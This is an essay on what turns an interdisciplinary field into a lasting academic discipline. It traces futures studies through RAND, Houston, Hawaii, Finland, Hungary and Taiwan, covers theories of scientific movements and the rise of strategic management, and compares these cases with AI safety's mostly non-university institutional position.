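# What determines whether an interdisciplinary field becomes a durable discipline, and what this means for AI safety

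## What makes a field of study a discipline

Universities sort most of what they teach and study into disciplines, such as physics, history and economics, and a large university usually has a department for each. The department teaches the subject, awards degrees in it and trains doctoral students, some of whom go on to teach it elsewhere. This system is fairly recent. Brint et al. report in *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (2012), drawing on the sociologist Andrew Abbott, that departments built around disciplines were an American invention that spread only slowly to Europe and Asia. Before the Second World War, most American departments had so few staff that the sociologist Jerry Jacobs compares them to lonely outposts in his book *In Defense of Disciplines* (2013).

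After the Second World War, researchers started many new fields between the existing disciplines. Some, such as computer science, gained departments, degrees and steady academic jobs for people with doctorates in the subject. Futures studies, the systematic study of possible, probable and preferred futures, gained journals and societies but few university posts. Scholars have offered several explanations for the difference. These explanations are relevant to AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, because the field has grown quickly and much of that growth has happened outside university departments.

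### Fields, disciplines, departments and centres

A field is a community of researchers who know one another's work and share a subject. It doesn't need a university's approval. A few dozen people who study volcanic lightning and read and criticise each other's papers form a field, even if one works in a physics department and another at a weather service.

A discipline is a field that many universities recognise by giving its members posts and tenure, awarding degrees in the subject, and leaving members to judge one another's work. Jacobs similarly defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field of study with degree-granting departments at a large number of colleges and universities. An interdisciplinary field has members from several existing disciplines and a subject that lies between them. Such a field can become a discipline, as computer science did within forty years.

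Departments and research centres each belong to a single university. A department hires staff, teaches undergraduates and awards degrees. A research centre brings together people who study a topic, often on grant money, and its academic members usually hold their posts in a department. When the grants stop, the centre can close. Its tenured members then return to their departments, but staff paid from the grants have to leave.

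A field can have a lot of money and many researchers and still not be a discipline. Jacobs gives the example of translational science, which studies how to turn basic biomedical research into treatments. When he was writing, it had new journals, scholarly societies and centres at many universities. The University of Pennsylvania was opening an institute for it with over eight hundred investigators, in a research complex that cost $370 million. One of the societies already called it a discipline. But no university had a department of translational science, and none awarded a bachelor's degree or a doctorate in it.

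Intellectual content does not distinguish disciplines from other fields very well. *What are Academic Disciplines?* (Krishnan, 2009) lists six marks of a discipline. Five are intellectual: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories that organise that knowledge, a technical language, and methods suited to the object. The sixth is institutional, meaning taught subjects, departments and professional associations. Krishnan thinks it may matter most, because only institutions let a discipline train its own successors. English literature is a discipline despite having no unifying theory or method and no stable object of research. Astronomy has all five intellectual marks, yet by Jacobs's count only 119 American colleges and universities offered a bachelor's degree in astronomy or astrophysics in 2009, while more than 800 offered one in physics.

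### Fields as organisations that run on reputation

*The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), an influential book by the British sociologist Richard Whitley, describes scientific fields as "reputational work organizations", held together by their members' need for a good reputation among other specialists. Scientists mostly choose their own tasks, whereas managers in a company assign tasks and decide pay and promotion. But scientists earn their reputations by producing results that other specialists accept and use, and universities hire and promote them on that basis. A field can therefore influence the work of scientists who have different employers. For example, a chemist at a small college in Ohio and a chemist at a laboratory in Japan write for the same journals and reviewers, and both will find it easier to get a better job if those reviewers think well of them.

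Fields vary in how firmly they steer their members. *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?* (Foss, 2007), a short account of Whitley's theory, lists one cause as whether members agree on exemplary problems and solutions. This power to steer is fairly new. Krishnan, following Whitley, notes that permanent paid posts in science were rare for most of the nineteenth century and that scientists had little say over who got them. Late in that century, academic associations began to evaluate work and publish it in their own journals, which gave them reputational control, the power to decide whose work counts as good.

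Whitley defines a field more strictly than people do in everyday use. *The Distinction of Fields (2019)*, an article on management research, draws eleven features of a field from his definition and finds that none of three busy research areas qualifies: corporate social responsibility, stakeholder theory and corporate political activity. Researchers can publish on the same topic for decades without needing one another's approval to advance their careers, and in that case they are not organised as a field in Whitley's sense.

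### A practical test

Whitley's features are hard to observe from outside. The management scholars Donald Hambrick and Ming-Jer Chen proposed a test that is easier to apply in *New Academic Fields as Admittance-Seeking Social Movements* (2008), which studies how their own subject, strategic management, found its place in business schools. They consider a field recognized when many major universities create posts for its members, give them tenure, ask them to judge tenure cases, and let them supervise graduate students.

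Universities can commit to a field to different degrees. A donor can fund a post for three years, but tenure binds the university for decades, whatever happens to the donor. When a university asks members of the field to judge tenure cases, it accepts that outsiders cannot judge them as well. This is an example of what Whitley calls reputational control, and one can look up whether a university does it. Members who supervise graduate students can also train their successors. Hambrick and Chen offer ten propositions about how fields reach this stage.

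The test gives no numbers for "many" and "major", so two people can apply it to the same field and disagree. *The Distinction of Fields* makes the more basic objection that Hambrick and Chen's model describes how a field consolidates and spreads but cannot show whether a field exists at all. That seems right, but it does little to undermine the test if one distinguishes a field from a discipline. A field can exist for years before any university creates a post for it, and the test identifies when universities have adopted it.

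### Why the job market sits at the centre

Many sociologists see the academic job market, in which departments hire people with doctorates in the department's own subject, as the core of a discipline. In "What Are Disciplines?" (2000), the philosopher and sociologist Stephen Turner argues that a field becomes a discipline when it has an internal labour market. Physics departments hire physicists, for example, so each department creates jobs for graduates of the others. He describes disciplines as "cartels that organize markets for the production and employment of students" and shut out job-seekers who trained in other subjects.

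Turner worried that disciplines could become rigid, but he also saw advantages in this arrangement. People with the same training can judge each other's work with some confidence, and whether the training is any good. Interdisciplinary programmes have no such market to protect them, so they are vulnerable when deans or funders change their minds. Turner thought this was why so many of them fail.

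In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), Abbott adds a reason why the arrangement is so hard to change. Disciplines organise both the undergraduate majors inside each American university and the national job market that connects the universities, and the two support each other. A university could replace its departments with units of its own design, but it would then be training doctoral students for posts that no other university offers.

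Demography, the study of populations, lacks this market. Jacobs notes that hardly any universities offer a doctorate in it and that none has a stand-alone department. Young demographers therefore apply for posts in sociology, or sometimes in anthropology, economics or public health. To get a job in sociology, they have to persuade the hiring committee that they are good sociologists, so they have reason to choose research topics that will help them do so.

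Jacobs accepts most of Turner's account but thinks that control of the job market, which helps a discipline keep going, doesn't explain where its first jobs came from. A great many universities have to create jobs before a cartel can control them. Universities copy one another, which helps any subject that nearly every college could plausibly want. This favours broad subjects over narrow ones, since a college may feel that it needs sociologists but can easily do without a gerontology department. Even after a cartel is established, the openings will disappear if undergraduates stop choosing the subject or colleagues in other departments lose respect for it, however tightly the cartel controls them.

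A new field may also have to compete with disciplines that already study its subject. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell blamed the "ethnocentrism of disciplines" for leaving gaps between them, since ambitious scholars work on whatever their own discipline considers central. Jacobs thinks that disciplines usually overlap, and gives the good example of education, which psychologists, sociologists, economists, anthropologists and political scientists all study. If Jacobs is right, starting a new field is harder than Campbell's account implies, because its founders will usually find that several disciplines already have people with tenure and students working on the subject.

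### Four outcomes

A new field can end up in one of four places, broadly speaking.

An interdisciplinary field can become an independent discipline, as computer science did. Purdue University opened the first computer science department in the United States in 1962. 601 American colleges and universities offered a bachelor's degree in the subject by 2009.

A field can survive with a community but few academic posts of its own, as demography does. Demography has the Population Association of America, respected journals and regular international meetings, and its specialists find work in the departments of other disciplines or in places such as the US Census Bureau.

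A field can lose its separate identity when a larger discipline takes over its questions and its people. Nuclear strategy was a distinct specialism in the 1950s, and Krishnan remarks that its vocabulary was so technical that only a small elite could follow the debates. Political scientists have since taken over most of its questions, and someone who wants to study deterrence today will probably do a doctorate in political science.

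An interdisciplinary field can also disappear. Memetics, which tried to explain culture as the spread of self-copying units called memes, drew on biology, psychology and anthropology. Its online journal ran from 1997 to 2005, and in the final volume Bruce Edmonds argued that the approach had failed to produce substantive results. The word "meme" became popular, but no discipline took over the field.

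A field stops existing separately whether it is absorbed or disappears, but the two outcomes have very different effects on research capacity, meaning the people, money, tools and institutions that let a field keep producing reliable work. Deterrence, which was absorbed, still has professors and doctoral students, while memetics, which disappeared, has almost none.

These outcomes have no sharp borders, because durability comes in degrees. In Jacobs's count of American bachelor's programmes for 2009, 1,378 institutions offered English, 827 economics, 462 anthropology, 288 classics and 121 linguistics, with no obvious cutoff. No discipline has its own department everywhere. Disciplines also lack the legal protection that professions have, since American states require a licence to practise medicine but not sociology.

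A field's position on this slope can also change. When Jacobs counted, fewer American institutions offered physics degrees than thirty years earlier. Many colleges no longer had a separate physics department because too few students majored in the subject, and much of their physics teaching was for students who were only meeting a general science requirement. Few people would call physics a marginal subject, but a field's intellectual standing and its hold on academic posts can weaken independently.

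### AI safety

Researchers in AI safety study how to prevent harm from AI systems. They test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, look for signs that it deceives its users, and try to work out from its internal computations why it behaves as it does. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People disagree about how much else the term "AI safety" should cover. Mathematicians and computer scientists had worried about uncontrollable machines since the mid-twentieth century, and a small group around what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000, worked on the problem with little attention from universities. The field took roughly its present shape in the mid-2010s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a wide audience. "Concrete Problems in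 AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, recast part of it as problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on.

AI safety researchers work for companies, nonprofits, governments and universities. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams with direct access to the companies' own models. Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research test models and develop methods for controlling them. The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and other governments have set up similar institutes. Some universities have centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which opened in 2016. Their academic members mostly hold posts in computer science, and a doctoral student who works on AI safety will normally graduate as a computer scientist. By Hambrick and Chen's test, then, AI safety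 is a field and not a discipline. The same is true of demography. But demographers who fail to find a university post can work for the Census Bureau, while many AI safety researchers never look for a university post.

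## Futures studies from RAND to a few surviving degree programmes

Futures studies, like AI safety, took shape mostly outside university departments. Many of its practitioners now call it foresight. By 1980 the field had bestselling authors, offices in Washington and an international federation. Four decades later it had hardly any degree programmes. Andy Hines (2023), in *Foresight in Higher Education*, reports that a worldwide search he took part in, conducted mainly on the web, found eleven graduate programmes. He thinks the true number is close to that.

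### Beginnings at RAND

A few American social scientists studied the future systematically before the Second World War. Kristóf and Nováky (2023), in *The Story of Futures Studies*, begin with the sociologists S. C. Gilfillan, who argued for drawing up alternative scenarios from a broad knowledge of history, and William Ogburn, who measured social trends in the 1930s. The field gained money and full-time staff during the Cold War. New weapons took so long to develop that American planners had to guess what an enemy might be able to do decades ahead, and the US Air Force set up a think tank, RAND, to help with such questions. In their mid-2000s essay *Has Futurism Failed?*, Rejeski and Olson trace two of the field's best-known tools to RAND: Herman Kahn's scenarios of nuclear war, and the Delphi technique, a way of pooling expert forecasts.

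Several RAND researchers left because they thought their methods could serve society more widely. They started the Institute for the Future, the Futures Group and Kahn's Hudson Institute. These independent organisations were funded by contracts and grants, so from the beginning a person could have a career in the field without a university post.

Futures studies had different founders in Europe. The Austrian writer Robert Jungk opened an institute for questions of the future in Vienna in 1964 and helped to found Mankind 2000 in London a year later. The group organised an international conference in Oslo in 1967 with the peace researcher Johan Galtung's institute there. Meetings in Kyoto and Bucharest followed, according to the World Futures Studies Federation's (WFSF) own history, and the Federation was founded in Paris in 1973. The historian Jenny Andersson's *The Future of the World* describes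 a "motley crew" that included Cold War warriors, nuclear scientists, journalists and peace activists. Some wanted a closed science of probabilities, while others thought that the future was open and that people should argue about which one they wanted.

The first societies and journals of futures studies appeared in the late 1960s: the World Future Society in the United States in 1966, *Futures* in 1968, and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1969. In *The First Fifteen Years*, the Dutch sociologist Bart van Steenbergen (2005) remembers the late 1960s and early 1970s as a boom, although people in the field were still arguing about what to call it.

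### Courses, degrees and offices in Washington

Universities began teaching the subject a little later. Hines credits the first course to the political scientist Jim Dator, who taught it at Virginia Tech in 1967, while Kristóf and Nováky credit the writer Alvin Toffler, who taught one at the New School in New York in 1966. They also mention a doctoral programme that began at the University of Massachusetts in 1969. In 1974 the Clear Lake campus of the University of Houston opened what Hines considers the first full graduate degree in the subject. Dator had meanwhile moved to the University of Hawaii, where he founded a research centre and, in 1977, set up a futures option within the master's degree in political science.

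Rejeski and Olson count dozens of courses and several degree programmes from this period. They connect these with a general optimism in the social sciences, when economists hoped to engineer uninterrupted prosperity and sociologists hoped to address the root causes of poverty. Hines adds that American universities were also trying out many kinds of experimental degree, including futures studies.

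The public was reading about the future as well. Toffler's *Future Shock* came out in 1970. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to an international group called the Club of Rome, used computer simulations to argue that growth in population and industry would hit limits within a hundred years. Daniel Bell, a highly regarded sociologist, published *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* in 1973.

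Rejeski and Olson take 1980 as the high point of futures studies in the United States. By 1975 the Congressional Research Service had a Futures Research Group with five analysts. The Office of Technology Assessment also wrote reports for Congress on emerging technologies. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered a study of the world's population, resources and environment up to the end of the century. It was published in 1980 as *The Global 2000 Report to the President* and sold 1.5 million copies. In the same year Toffler published *The Third Wave*, and a World Future Society assembly drew a crowd that no later one had matched when Rejeski and Olson wrote.

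### The reversal

Critics were already pointing to forecasts that had failed, such as the "leisure society" that automation was supposed to bring, and to forecasts that contradicted one another. They also complained that futurists tended to predict whatever suited their politics. Business leaders and politicians had welcomed Kahn's scenarios of rapid growth, but most rejected the gloomier work.

Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 promising a smaller government, and his administration therefore had less use for long-range public planning. The Congressional Research Service lost its futures group in the early 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lasted until 1995, when a new Republican majority in Congress closed it. OTA's opponents suspected it of a liberal bias and joked that its real business was "technology arrestment". The Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future also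 closed.

Rejeski and Olson list the Congressional Budget Office alongside the Futures Research Group and OTA as places where Congress considered the long term in the 1970s. The Budget Office, which produces long-term projections of federal spending, survived. Congress needs its figures for every budget debate, and most of its staff are economists, backed by a large discipline. No established discipline or yearly procedure depended on the Futures Research Group, so it was easy to close.

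Rejeski and Olson's second cause is the loss of the founding generation, including Kahn, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the economist Kenneth Boulding and the designer Buckminster Fuller, which they say lowered "the IQ level, visibility, and legitimacy of the whole field". The deaths cannot account for the timing of the decline, because Mead died in 1978, before the peak, and Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, lived until 2001. They still exposed a weakness, because most of these people had made their names in other disciplines and brought that standing with them. Anthropology departments had trained plenty of anthropologists by the time Mead died, but futures studies had trained very few people who could take over from her as a futurist.

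Michael Marien, who edited the field's main bibliography, estimated that by the mid-2000s writers were producing about half as many works on the future as in the mid-1970s. WFSF (2008) mentions a run of resignations from the federation's executive board and a "general organizational malaise within the membership". The federation has since recovered. WFSF's *The World Futures Studies Federation (2017–2025)* describes world conferences in Mexico City, Berlin, Paris and Cape Town and a new scheme for accrediting university programmes.

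The political story is mostly American. After the Cold War, countries including Norway, Germany, Britain, Finland, Poland and Kenya ran national foresight exercises. These gave futurists work, but a government can run such an exercise with economists and engineers, without creating any professorships.

### What became of the American programmes

Hines has run the Houston programme since 2014 and might be expected to describe the field favourably, but he writes that the state of foresight in American higher education "remains precarious". He describes his survey as a sample, not a full count. These are the main programmes and centres in it, with later information on Houston and Hawaii.

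| Began | Programme | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | Center for Futures Research, University of Southern California | Closed in 1987 |
| 1974 | Master's degree, University of Houston–Clear Lake | Moved to the main campus in 2007; open in 2026 |
| 1977 | Futures option in the political science master's, University of Hawaii | Open in 2026 |
| 2006 | Master's in strategic foresight, Regent University | Closed about ten years later; a doctoral major continued |
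| 2014 | MBA in strategic foresight, California College of the Arts | Closed a few years later |
| 2023 | Master's in futures and design, Arizona State University | Due to open that autumn when Hines wrote |

The futures studies programme at the University of Hawaii at Manoa has lasted by operating within political science. The university's *Academic Offerings* lists undergraduate courses and the Alternative Futures option, whose graduates receive a degree in political science. In a report to the state legislature, the university says that scores of the option's graduates became futures consultants.

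Elsewhere, professors interested in the future added a course or two to existing programmes, as Wendell Bell did in sociology at Yale and Warren Wagar in history at Binghamton. Such courses usually ended when the professor left. A community college in Maryland ran futures courses and an institute for several years, until their leader retired. In the early 2000s the business school at the University of Notre Dame made a foresight course compulsory for all its undergraduates, and the course's leaders urged other business schools to do the same. As far as Hines can tell, none did. This matters partly because, as Jacobs points out, subjects spread when universities copy one another, and a course that no other university copies creates no jobs elsewhere.

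Hines gives three reasons for the field's weakness. Universities have disliked small niche programmes for decades. Foresight does not fit naturally in any one school, since it could go in humanities, business or technology. And no American university has managed to establish an undergraduate major, which would bring in far more students than a master's degree and supply it with applicants.

Dator (1996), in *Futures studies as applied knowledge*, sorts university subjects into natural sciences, humanities, performing arts, social sciences and applied or professional subjects, and argues that futures studies is none of these. He found no entry for it in the nineteen-page index of the standard American directory of graduate programmes, published in 1991, although a few universities offered such programmes. But he also notes that women's studies, ethnic studies and environmental studies were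 thriving on campuses at the time. Those subjects did not fit the old categories very well either, so a poor fit cannot be the whole explanation. The lack of an undergraduate major looks more important, since even a small discipline such as astronomy has one at many American universities.

### How Houston stayed open

The Houston programme nearly closed more than once. It began with five tenured professors, two hired for the purpose and three borrowed from education and public administration. NASA's space centre was across the street and sponsored research with the programme on the long-term future of space. Students catalogued and debated the big issues of the day.

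Enrolment began to fall at the end of the 1970s, before Reagan took office and before any of the congressional bodies had closed, so the political reversal can't have caused the programme's first crisis. The faculty decided that a purely academic degree would not last. They recruited Oliver Markley from the Stanford Research Institute, and he and a colleague, Peter Bishop, turned the programme into professional training for people who wanted to work as futurists.

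The Houston programme then had to find students who couldn't move to the city. In 1995 it offered a summer version, with six weeks of intensive classes followed by a year of assignments at home, which many students struggled to finish. From 2002 Bishop converted one course a year so that students could attend remotely. He also started a week-long boot camp for the general public, which brought in students for the degree.

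In the 2000s the state's finances worsened, and Bishop became the only tenured professor left. The Clear Lake campus wanted to get rid of small programmes, so in 2007 this one moved to the College of Technology on the main Houston campus, which had offered to take it. Since then one tenured professor has run it with a network of adjuncts paid by the course. Hines took over from Bishop in 2014 and built up sponsored research to roughly one or two projects each semester, which bring the university money and give students paid work. Enrolment more than doubled during the Covid pandemic and later settled well above its old level.

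The programme is still open. The University of Houston's *Master of Science in Foresight* describes an online degree of thirty credit hours that includes projects for real clients. In 2026 Hines announced that he was starting his thirteenth year in charge.

The programme's survival owed a good deal to luck, since a different dean might not have made the offer in 2007. Its low cost and the demand from people who want foresight skills for their jobs also helped. By 2023 it had produced more than 400 graduates in almost fifty years, about eight a year. That is enough to sustain a master's programme but not to persuade a university to hire a second tenured professor. The programme has also done little to create academic jobs elsewhere. Hines has a doctorate from Leeds Metropolitan University in Britain, where he studied under the staff of a foresight master's that had already closed.

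### Finland, Hungary and Taiwan

Futures studies probably comes closest to being an ordinary university subject in Finland. The Finland Futures Research Centre is a department of the Turku School of Economics. The University of Turku's *Studying at the Finland Futures Research Centre* lists futures studies as a major subject, with a master's degree and postgraduate study, and describes a national network of universities that offer a minor in it. The university's *Assistant or Associate Professor (tenure track) in Futures Studies*, a job advertisement that closed in May 2026, asked for a research record in futures or foresight studies and gave particular weight to articles in the field's leading journals. The department was hiring a specialist in its own subject and judging applicants partly by the field's own standards, which is what Turner means by an internal labour market. This market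 is very small, because a new doctor of futures studies who doesn't get the job at Turku has few other departments to apply to.

The Hungarian Academy of Sciences declared futures research an independent discipline in 1976 and gave it a committee, according to *The 50-Year History of Academic Futures Studies in Hungary* by Hideg, Gáspár and Márton. Géza Kovács, an economist at the Karl Marx University of Economics in Budapest, had led a study called *Hungary in 2000*, which helped persuade the Academy. He presented futures research as an outer circle of socialist planning that would put the plans on a scientific footing. The National Planning Office and the ministries used its forecasts, the Academy regularly paid for research groups, and the field had its own journal until the mid-1980s.

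When the socialist system fell in 1989, the field lost the Planning Office and its other customers. Large Hungarian firms closed or passed to foreign owners, and small firms could not afford futurists. Researchers continued on basic research grants and became well known abroad, partly for work on the theory of the field. Ministries and councils commissioned a few studies between 1996 and 2009, but none after that. In 2012 the Academy merged the committee with its statistics committee. Of the three scholars who wrote the history, one has retired, one works in a decision sciences department and one in a department of sustainability management. The Academy's declaration had given the field a title, money and a forum, but it did not give Hungarian universities a reason to keep hiring futurists after the state stopped asking for forecasts.

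In Taiwan, futures studies was backed by one man, Clement Chang, the founder and long-time president of Tamkang University. Leong's *A Created Future* describes how he met Herman Kahn at a workshop in the United States in the 1960s and came home convinced of the field's value. Tamkang required every undergraduate to take a futures course and developed more than eighty such courses. Over 120,000 students have taken them, a scale no American university came near. The university launched the *Journal of Futures Studies* in 1996 and brought its graduate programmes together in a Graduate Institute of Futures Studies in 2002.

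Chang stepped down in 2004, and his daughter Flora Chang succeeded him and kept the courses going until she retired as president in 2018. By then Taiwan's birth rate had been falling for decades and universities were short of students. Tamkang's vice president for academic affairs says the Ministry of Education forced the university to drop the futures requirement around 2019. The university's newspaper, the Tamkang Times, still reported in 2025 that all undergraduates must take futures courses, but the vice president's account is more detailed and probably right. The university now requires courses in AI and sustainability. About 3,000 students a year still choose a futures course, down from 4,000 or 5,000, and in 2024 the graduate institute merged into a new department of education and futures design. The futurist Sohail Inayatullah, who has taught at Tamkang for many years, told Leong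 that futures studies had been the jewel in the crown of a family business, which made it "an easy target".

The Taiwanese case is in one way more encouraging than the Hungarian one. Most of the students stayed after the requirement ended, which suggests that many of them wanted the courses. At least one other university, Northwestern University in the Philippines, has now made futures thinking compulsory for all its undergraduates.

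### Did futures studies become a discipline in the 1960s?

Kristóf and Nováky write that futures studies was "a generally accepted academic discipline by the 1960s". Their evidence is that most of the field's global federations and prestigious journals date from that decade, when master's and doctoral programmes also began.

Their own dates do not support this well. By the end of 1969 the field had the World Future Society, two journals less than two years old, a course or two and the doctoral programme in Massachusetts. The WFSF and the Houston master's followed in the 1970s. Even Hungary's Academy, which granted the title unusually early, did so only in 1976.

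The disagreement is partly about terms. By calling the field "mature" by the 1990s, Kristóf and Nováky mean that futurists shared concepts, aims, ethics, methods and a body of results. These resemble Krishnan's five intellectual marks of a discipline, and the field arguably had some of them. But it has never had the institutional mark. After fifty years, only a handful of universities meet Hambrick and Chen's test, and doubled enrolment at Houston has not changed that. Futures studies is a lasting field with a few departments and degrees, and calling it a discipline in the 1960s mistakes its societies and journals for a place in universities.

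### Sardar's case against becoming a discipline

The writer Ziauddin Sardar thought that establishing futures studies as a discipline would be worse than the lack of posts that this history has so far treated as a failure. In *Colonising the future*, Sardar (1993) wrote that the field was "not a fully fledged discipline" but expected it to become one before long. He feared that it would then become a tool for pushing non-Western cultures to the margins of their own future.

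He argues that a discipline produces its authorities through citation. Scholars cite one another, and the most cited come to look important. Their work is then listed in bibliographies and included in textbooks, from which newcomers learn whom to cite. This can exclude people without anyone intending it. The main bibliography, *Future Survey*, covered only works in English, mostly by Americans writing about American problems, because its editor had limited time and money. A UNESCO guide meant for the whole world opened in 1992 with four bibliographies that together contained one entry by a non-Western writer. An early textbook named eleven masters of the field, all of them white and ten of them men. For another book, *What Futurists Believe*, ten corporate subscribers helped choose seventeen futurists from a list of 125. All seventeen were white men, and their average age was 58.

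Sardar argued that Western scholars had become the authorities in development studies in the same way. Their textbooks went to universities in poor countries, and then the scholars followed as consultants and wrote national development plans that took little account of local people. He thought the same thing was beginning to happen in futures studies, and named Malaysia's *Vision 2020* as a plan that took its priorities from the American *Global 2000* report.

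Sardar's account of the reference books is convincing evidence that the field was narrow. His inference from this to disciplines is weaker, because futures studies built this narrow canon while it had almost no departments. A field evidently does not need to become a discipline to shut people out. Sardar could reply that a discipline would make the canon much harder to dislodge, since doctoral students would need its authorities' approval to get jobs. Turner's picture of disciplines as cartels somewhat supports this.

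Tamkang is the best evidence on the other side. Three years after Sardar's article, it launched the *Journal of Futures Studies*, which is published in Taiwan and has had the Pakistani-born Inayatullah as an editor. In 2015 its futures institute founded the Asia-Pacific Futures Network to explore specifically Asian futures, and the network has since met in several Asian countries. Non-Western futurists got their own journal and conference because a university in Taiwan paid for posts and degrees in the subject.

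## How new fields win admission to the university

Tamkang's futurists owed their posts to a university president who believed in the subject. Most founders of new fields have no such ally and have to win over deans, hiring committees and professors in other departments, many of whom want the same money for their own subjects. Some sociologists think founders do this much as activists change a government or a company, by organising, recruiting, raising money and looking for words that will persuade outsiders.

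### Scientific movements

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) examines when a new way of thinking wins followers, prestige and some institutional stability. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others" in the scholarly community. Chemists who extend a theory that every other chemist accepts don't need a movement, even if they work in large teams, because they meet no resistance. A movement also has a fairly coherent programme, depends on organised effort and lasts for a limited time. Every movement is political in the sense that its members want a larger share of the attention, money and posts that scholars compete for.

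Resistance to a new interdisciplinary field is often mild. Professors in other departments rarely denounce it, but they vote to fill vacant posts with people from their own subjects.

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions, each about what makes a movement more likely to arise or succeed.

A movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main ideas of their day. Breaking with the mainstream is a career risk, and the risk is smaller for an eminent professor than for a new lecturer. One example is ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations, which began when Harold Garfinkel rejected the approach of Talcott Parsons, then the most powerful theorist in American sociology. Newcomers can bring complaints too. Women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s found that its accepted ideas didn't match their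 own experience.

A movement is more likely to succeed when its members can get the resources they need. The most basic are money and places to publish, but members also need jobs, prestige, and departments or networks to coordinate through. Eventually, some of them must hold secure academic posts.

A new field's success also depends on having places where its members can spend enough time with potential recruits to win them over. These are mostly laboratories, conferences, research retreats and departments. The best are those with graduate students, who haven't yet settled on a subject.

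Finally, members have to present their ideas in ways that matter to scholars who don't yet share them. This includes telling a story about how the movement began, explaining how it differs from its rivals, and showing recruits what kind of scholar they would become by joining.

Frickel had earlier studied genetic toxicology, which tests whether chemicals damage genes, and its history illustrates the propositions. In the late 1960s several prominent geneticists began to warn that new chemicals might be causing mutations that people would pass on to their children. They included Alexander Hollaender, who had run the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate with a newspaper column. Hollaender and others founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in 1969. They presented mutation as an environmental problem, which brought in toxicologists and government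 scientists who would have had little interest in a dispute within genetics. Regulators now require genetic tests on new drugs, so the field has plenty of work, but its researchers mostly hold posts in other subjects, such as toxicology and public health. The movement won institutional stability, which counts as success by Frickel and Gross's standard, but it did not produce a discipline.

AI safety has much of what the four propositions call for. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have both warned publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Foundations and AI companies pay for research. Fellowship programmes such as MATS, in Berkeley, serve directly as recruiting sites by putting newcomers to work beside experienced researchers for several weeks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" framed the subject for machine-learning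 researchers. The field is weakest on secure academic posts.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed Frickel about the theory in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). Frickel suggested that it might help scientists who want to change the direction of their own fields. Many of them believe that the best new ideas drive science, which he thought largely mistaken. In his view, good ideas are necessary but not enough, and "winning ideas are ideas whose champions strategically organize support for their projects". He gave the example of climate science, where researchers had strong data but their opponents organised first. He also said that the theory was "still under development" as a practical recipe.

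The blog essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* questions whether Frickel and Gross have a general theory at all, since they list conditions that help a movement but say little about how particular institutions or networks produced a particular result. The sociologist Charles Tilly had often made the same complaint about research on political protest. He thought that episodes of protest vary too much for a list of common conditions to explain them, and that scholars learn more from the processes that recur within them. The objection has some force. It matters to a founder whether money helps by paying doctoral students or by impressing a dean, and Frickel and Gross's second proposition doesn't distinguish between the two.

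### Fields that ask for admission

Frickel and Gross describe movements that challenge the dominant view. *New Academic Fields as Admittance-Seeking Social Movements*, by Hambrick and Chen, describes movements that seek a place beside the existing disciplines rather than trying to overturn them. Their members need the approval of senior professors in those disciplines.

Hambrick and Chen divide an aspiring field's effort to win admission to the university into three elements: differentiation, mobilization and legitimacy-building. Their ten propositions concern what helps a field with each.

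Differentiation means showing that the field deals with an important problem that no existing field handles properly. A founder can fail at this if other professors think the problem is trivial, or if they agree it is important but say their own department already covers it.

Mobilization means turning scattered individuals into a group that can act together. Outside events may help by creating new funding or posts. The individuals also need a reason to work for a common cause, which they have if their careers depend on it. And they need somewhere to meet and publish, so they set up conferences, newsletters, societies and journals.

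Legitimacy-building means convincing the rest of the university that a new field's work is sound. Its members can do this partly through the quality of their ideas and findings. They can also adopt the methods and style of respected neighbouring disciplines, so that an economist or psychologist will recognise their articles as research.

A new field must distinguish itself from established disciplines while earning their respect, and these aims conflict. Its founders must argue, for example, that no economist could do their work in order to get a post, but they may then have to show that the work meets economists' standards before the person hired can get tenure. Neighbouring disciplines have a reason to take over a field that resembles them too closely, but a field that differs too much does not look like serious scholarship.

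### Strategic management

Strategic management is the study of how the people who run a whole firm decide what it should do and how it will compete. It began as a course called business policy, which Harvard's business school introduced in 1912 and other schools copied. Students took it near the end of their degree to draw together what they had learned about finance, marketing and production. The teachers worked through the problems of one company after another. Few did research on the subject, which had little standing among scholars.

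In 1969 the body that accredits American business schools required accredited schools to teach policy-making for the whole firm. Most schools met the requirement with a business policy course. In 1970 ten professors met to discuss the future of the subject, and by 1971 the Academy of Management, the main American association of management scholars, had a division for it.

The Academy division gave policy teachers a place to meet but no research tradition. Dan Schendel and Charles Hofer tried to supply one by holding a conference in Pittsburgh in 1977, where scholars reviewed what they knew about strategy and what they needed to find out. The conference led to a book, *Strategic Management: A New View of Business Policy and Planning* (1979). The new name was well chosen, because "business policy" was the name of a course, while "strategic management" was something that companies do and that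 researchers can therefore study. The Academy's division still kept "policy" in its title until the 2010s. Schendel launched the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1980, and the Strategic Management Society formed at about the same time.

Meanwhile, policy professors were learning to write for sceptics in other fields, which gave deans evidence that they could do research. Kenneth Hatten and Schendel used statistics on American brewers from 1952 to 1971 to show that the same conduct could be profitable for some brewers and not for others. They published the result in 1977 in the *Journal of Industrial Economics*, where economists would judge it. Richard Rumelt's *Strategy, Structure, and Economic Performance* (1974) compared large American companies and found that those expanding into businesses related to their existing strengths tended to do best. Michael Porter's *Competitive Strategy*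 (1980) turned the economics of industries into advice for managers.

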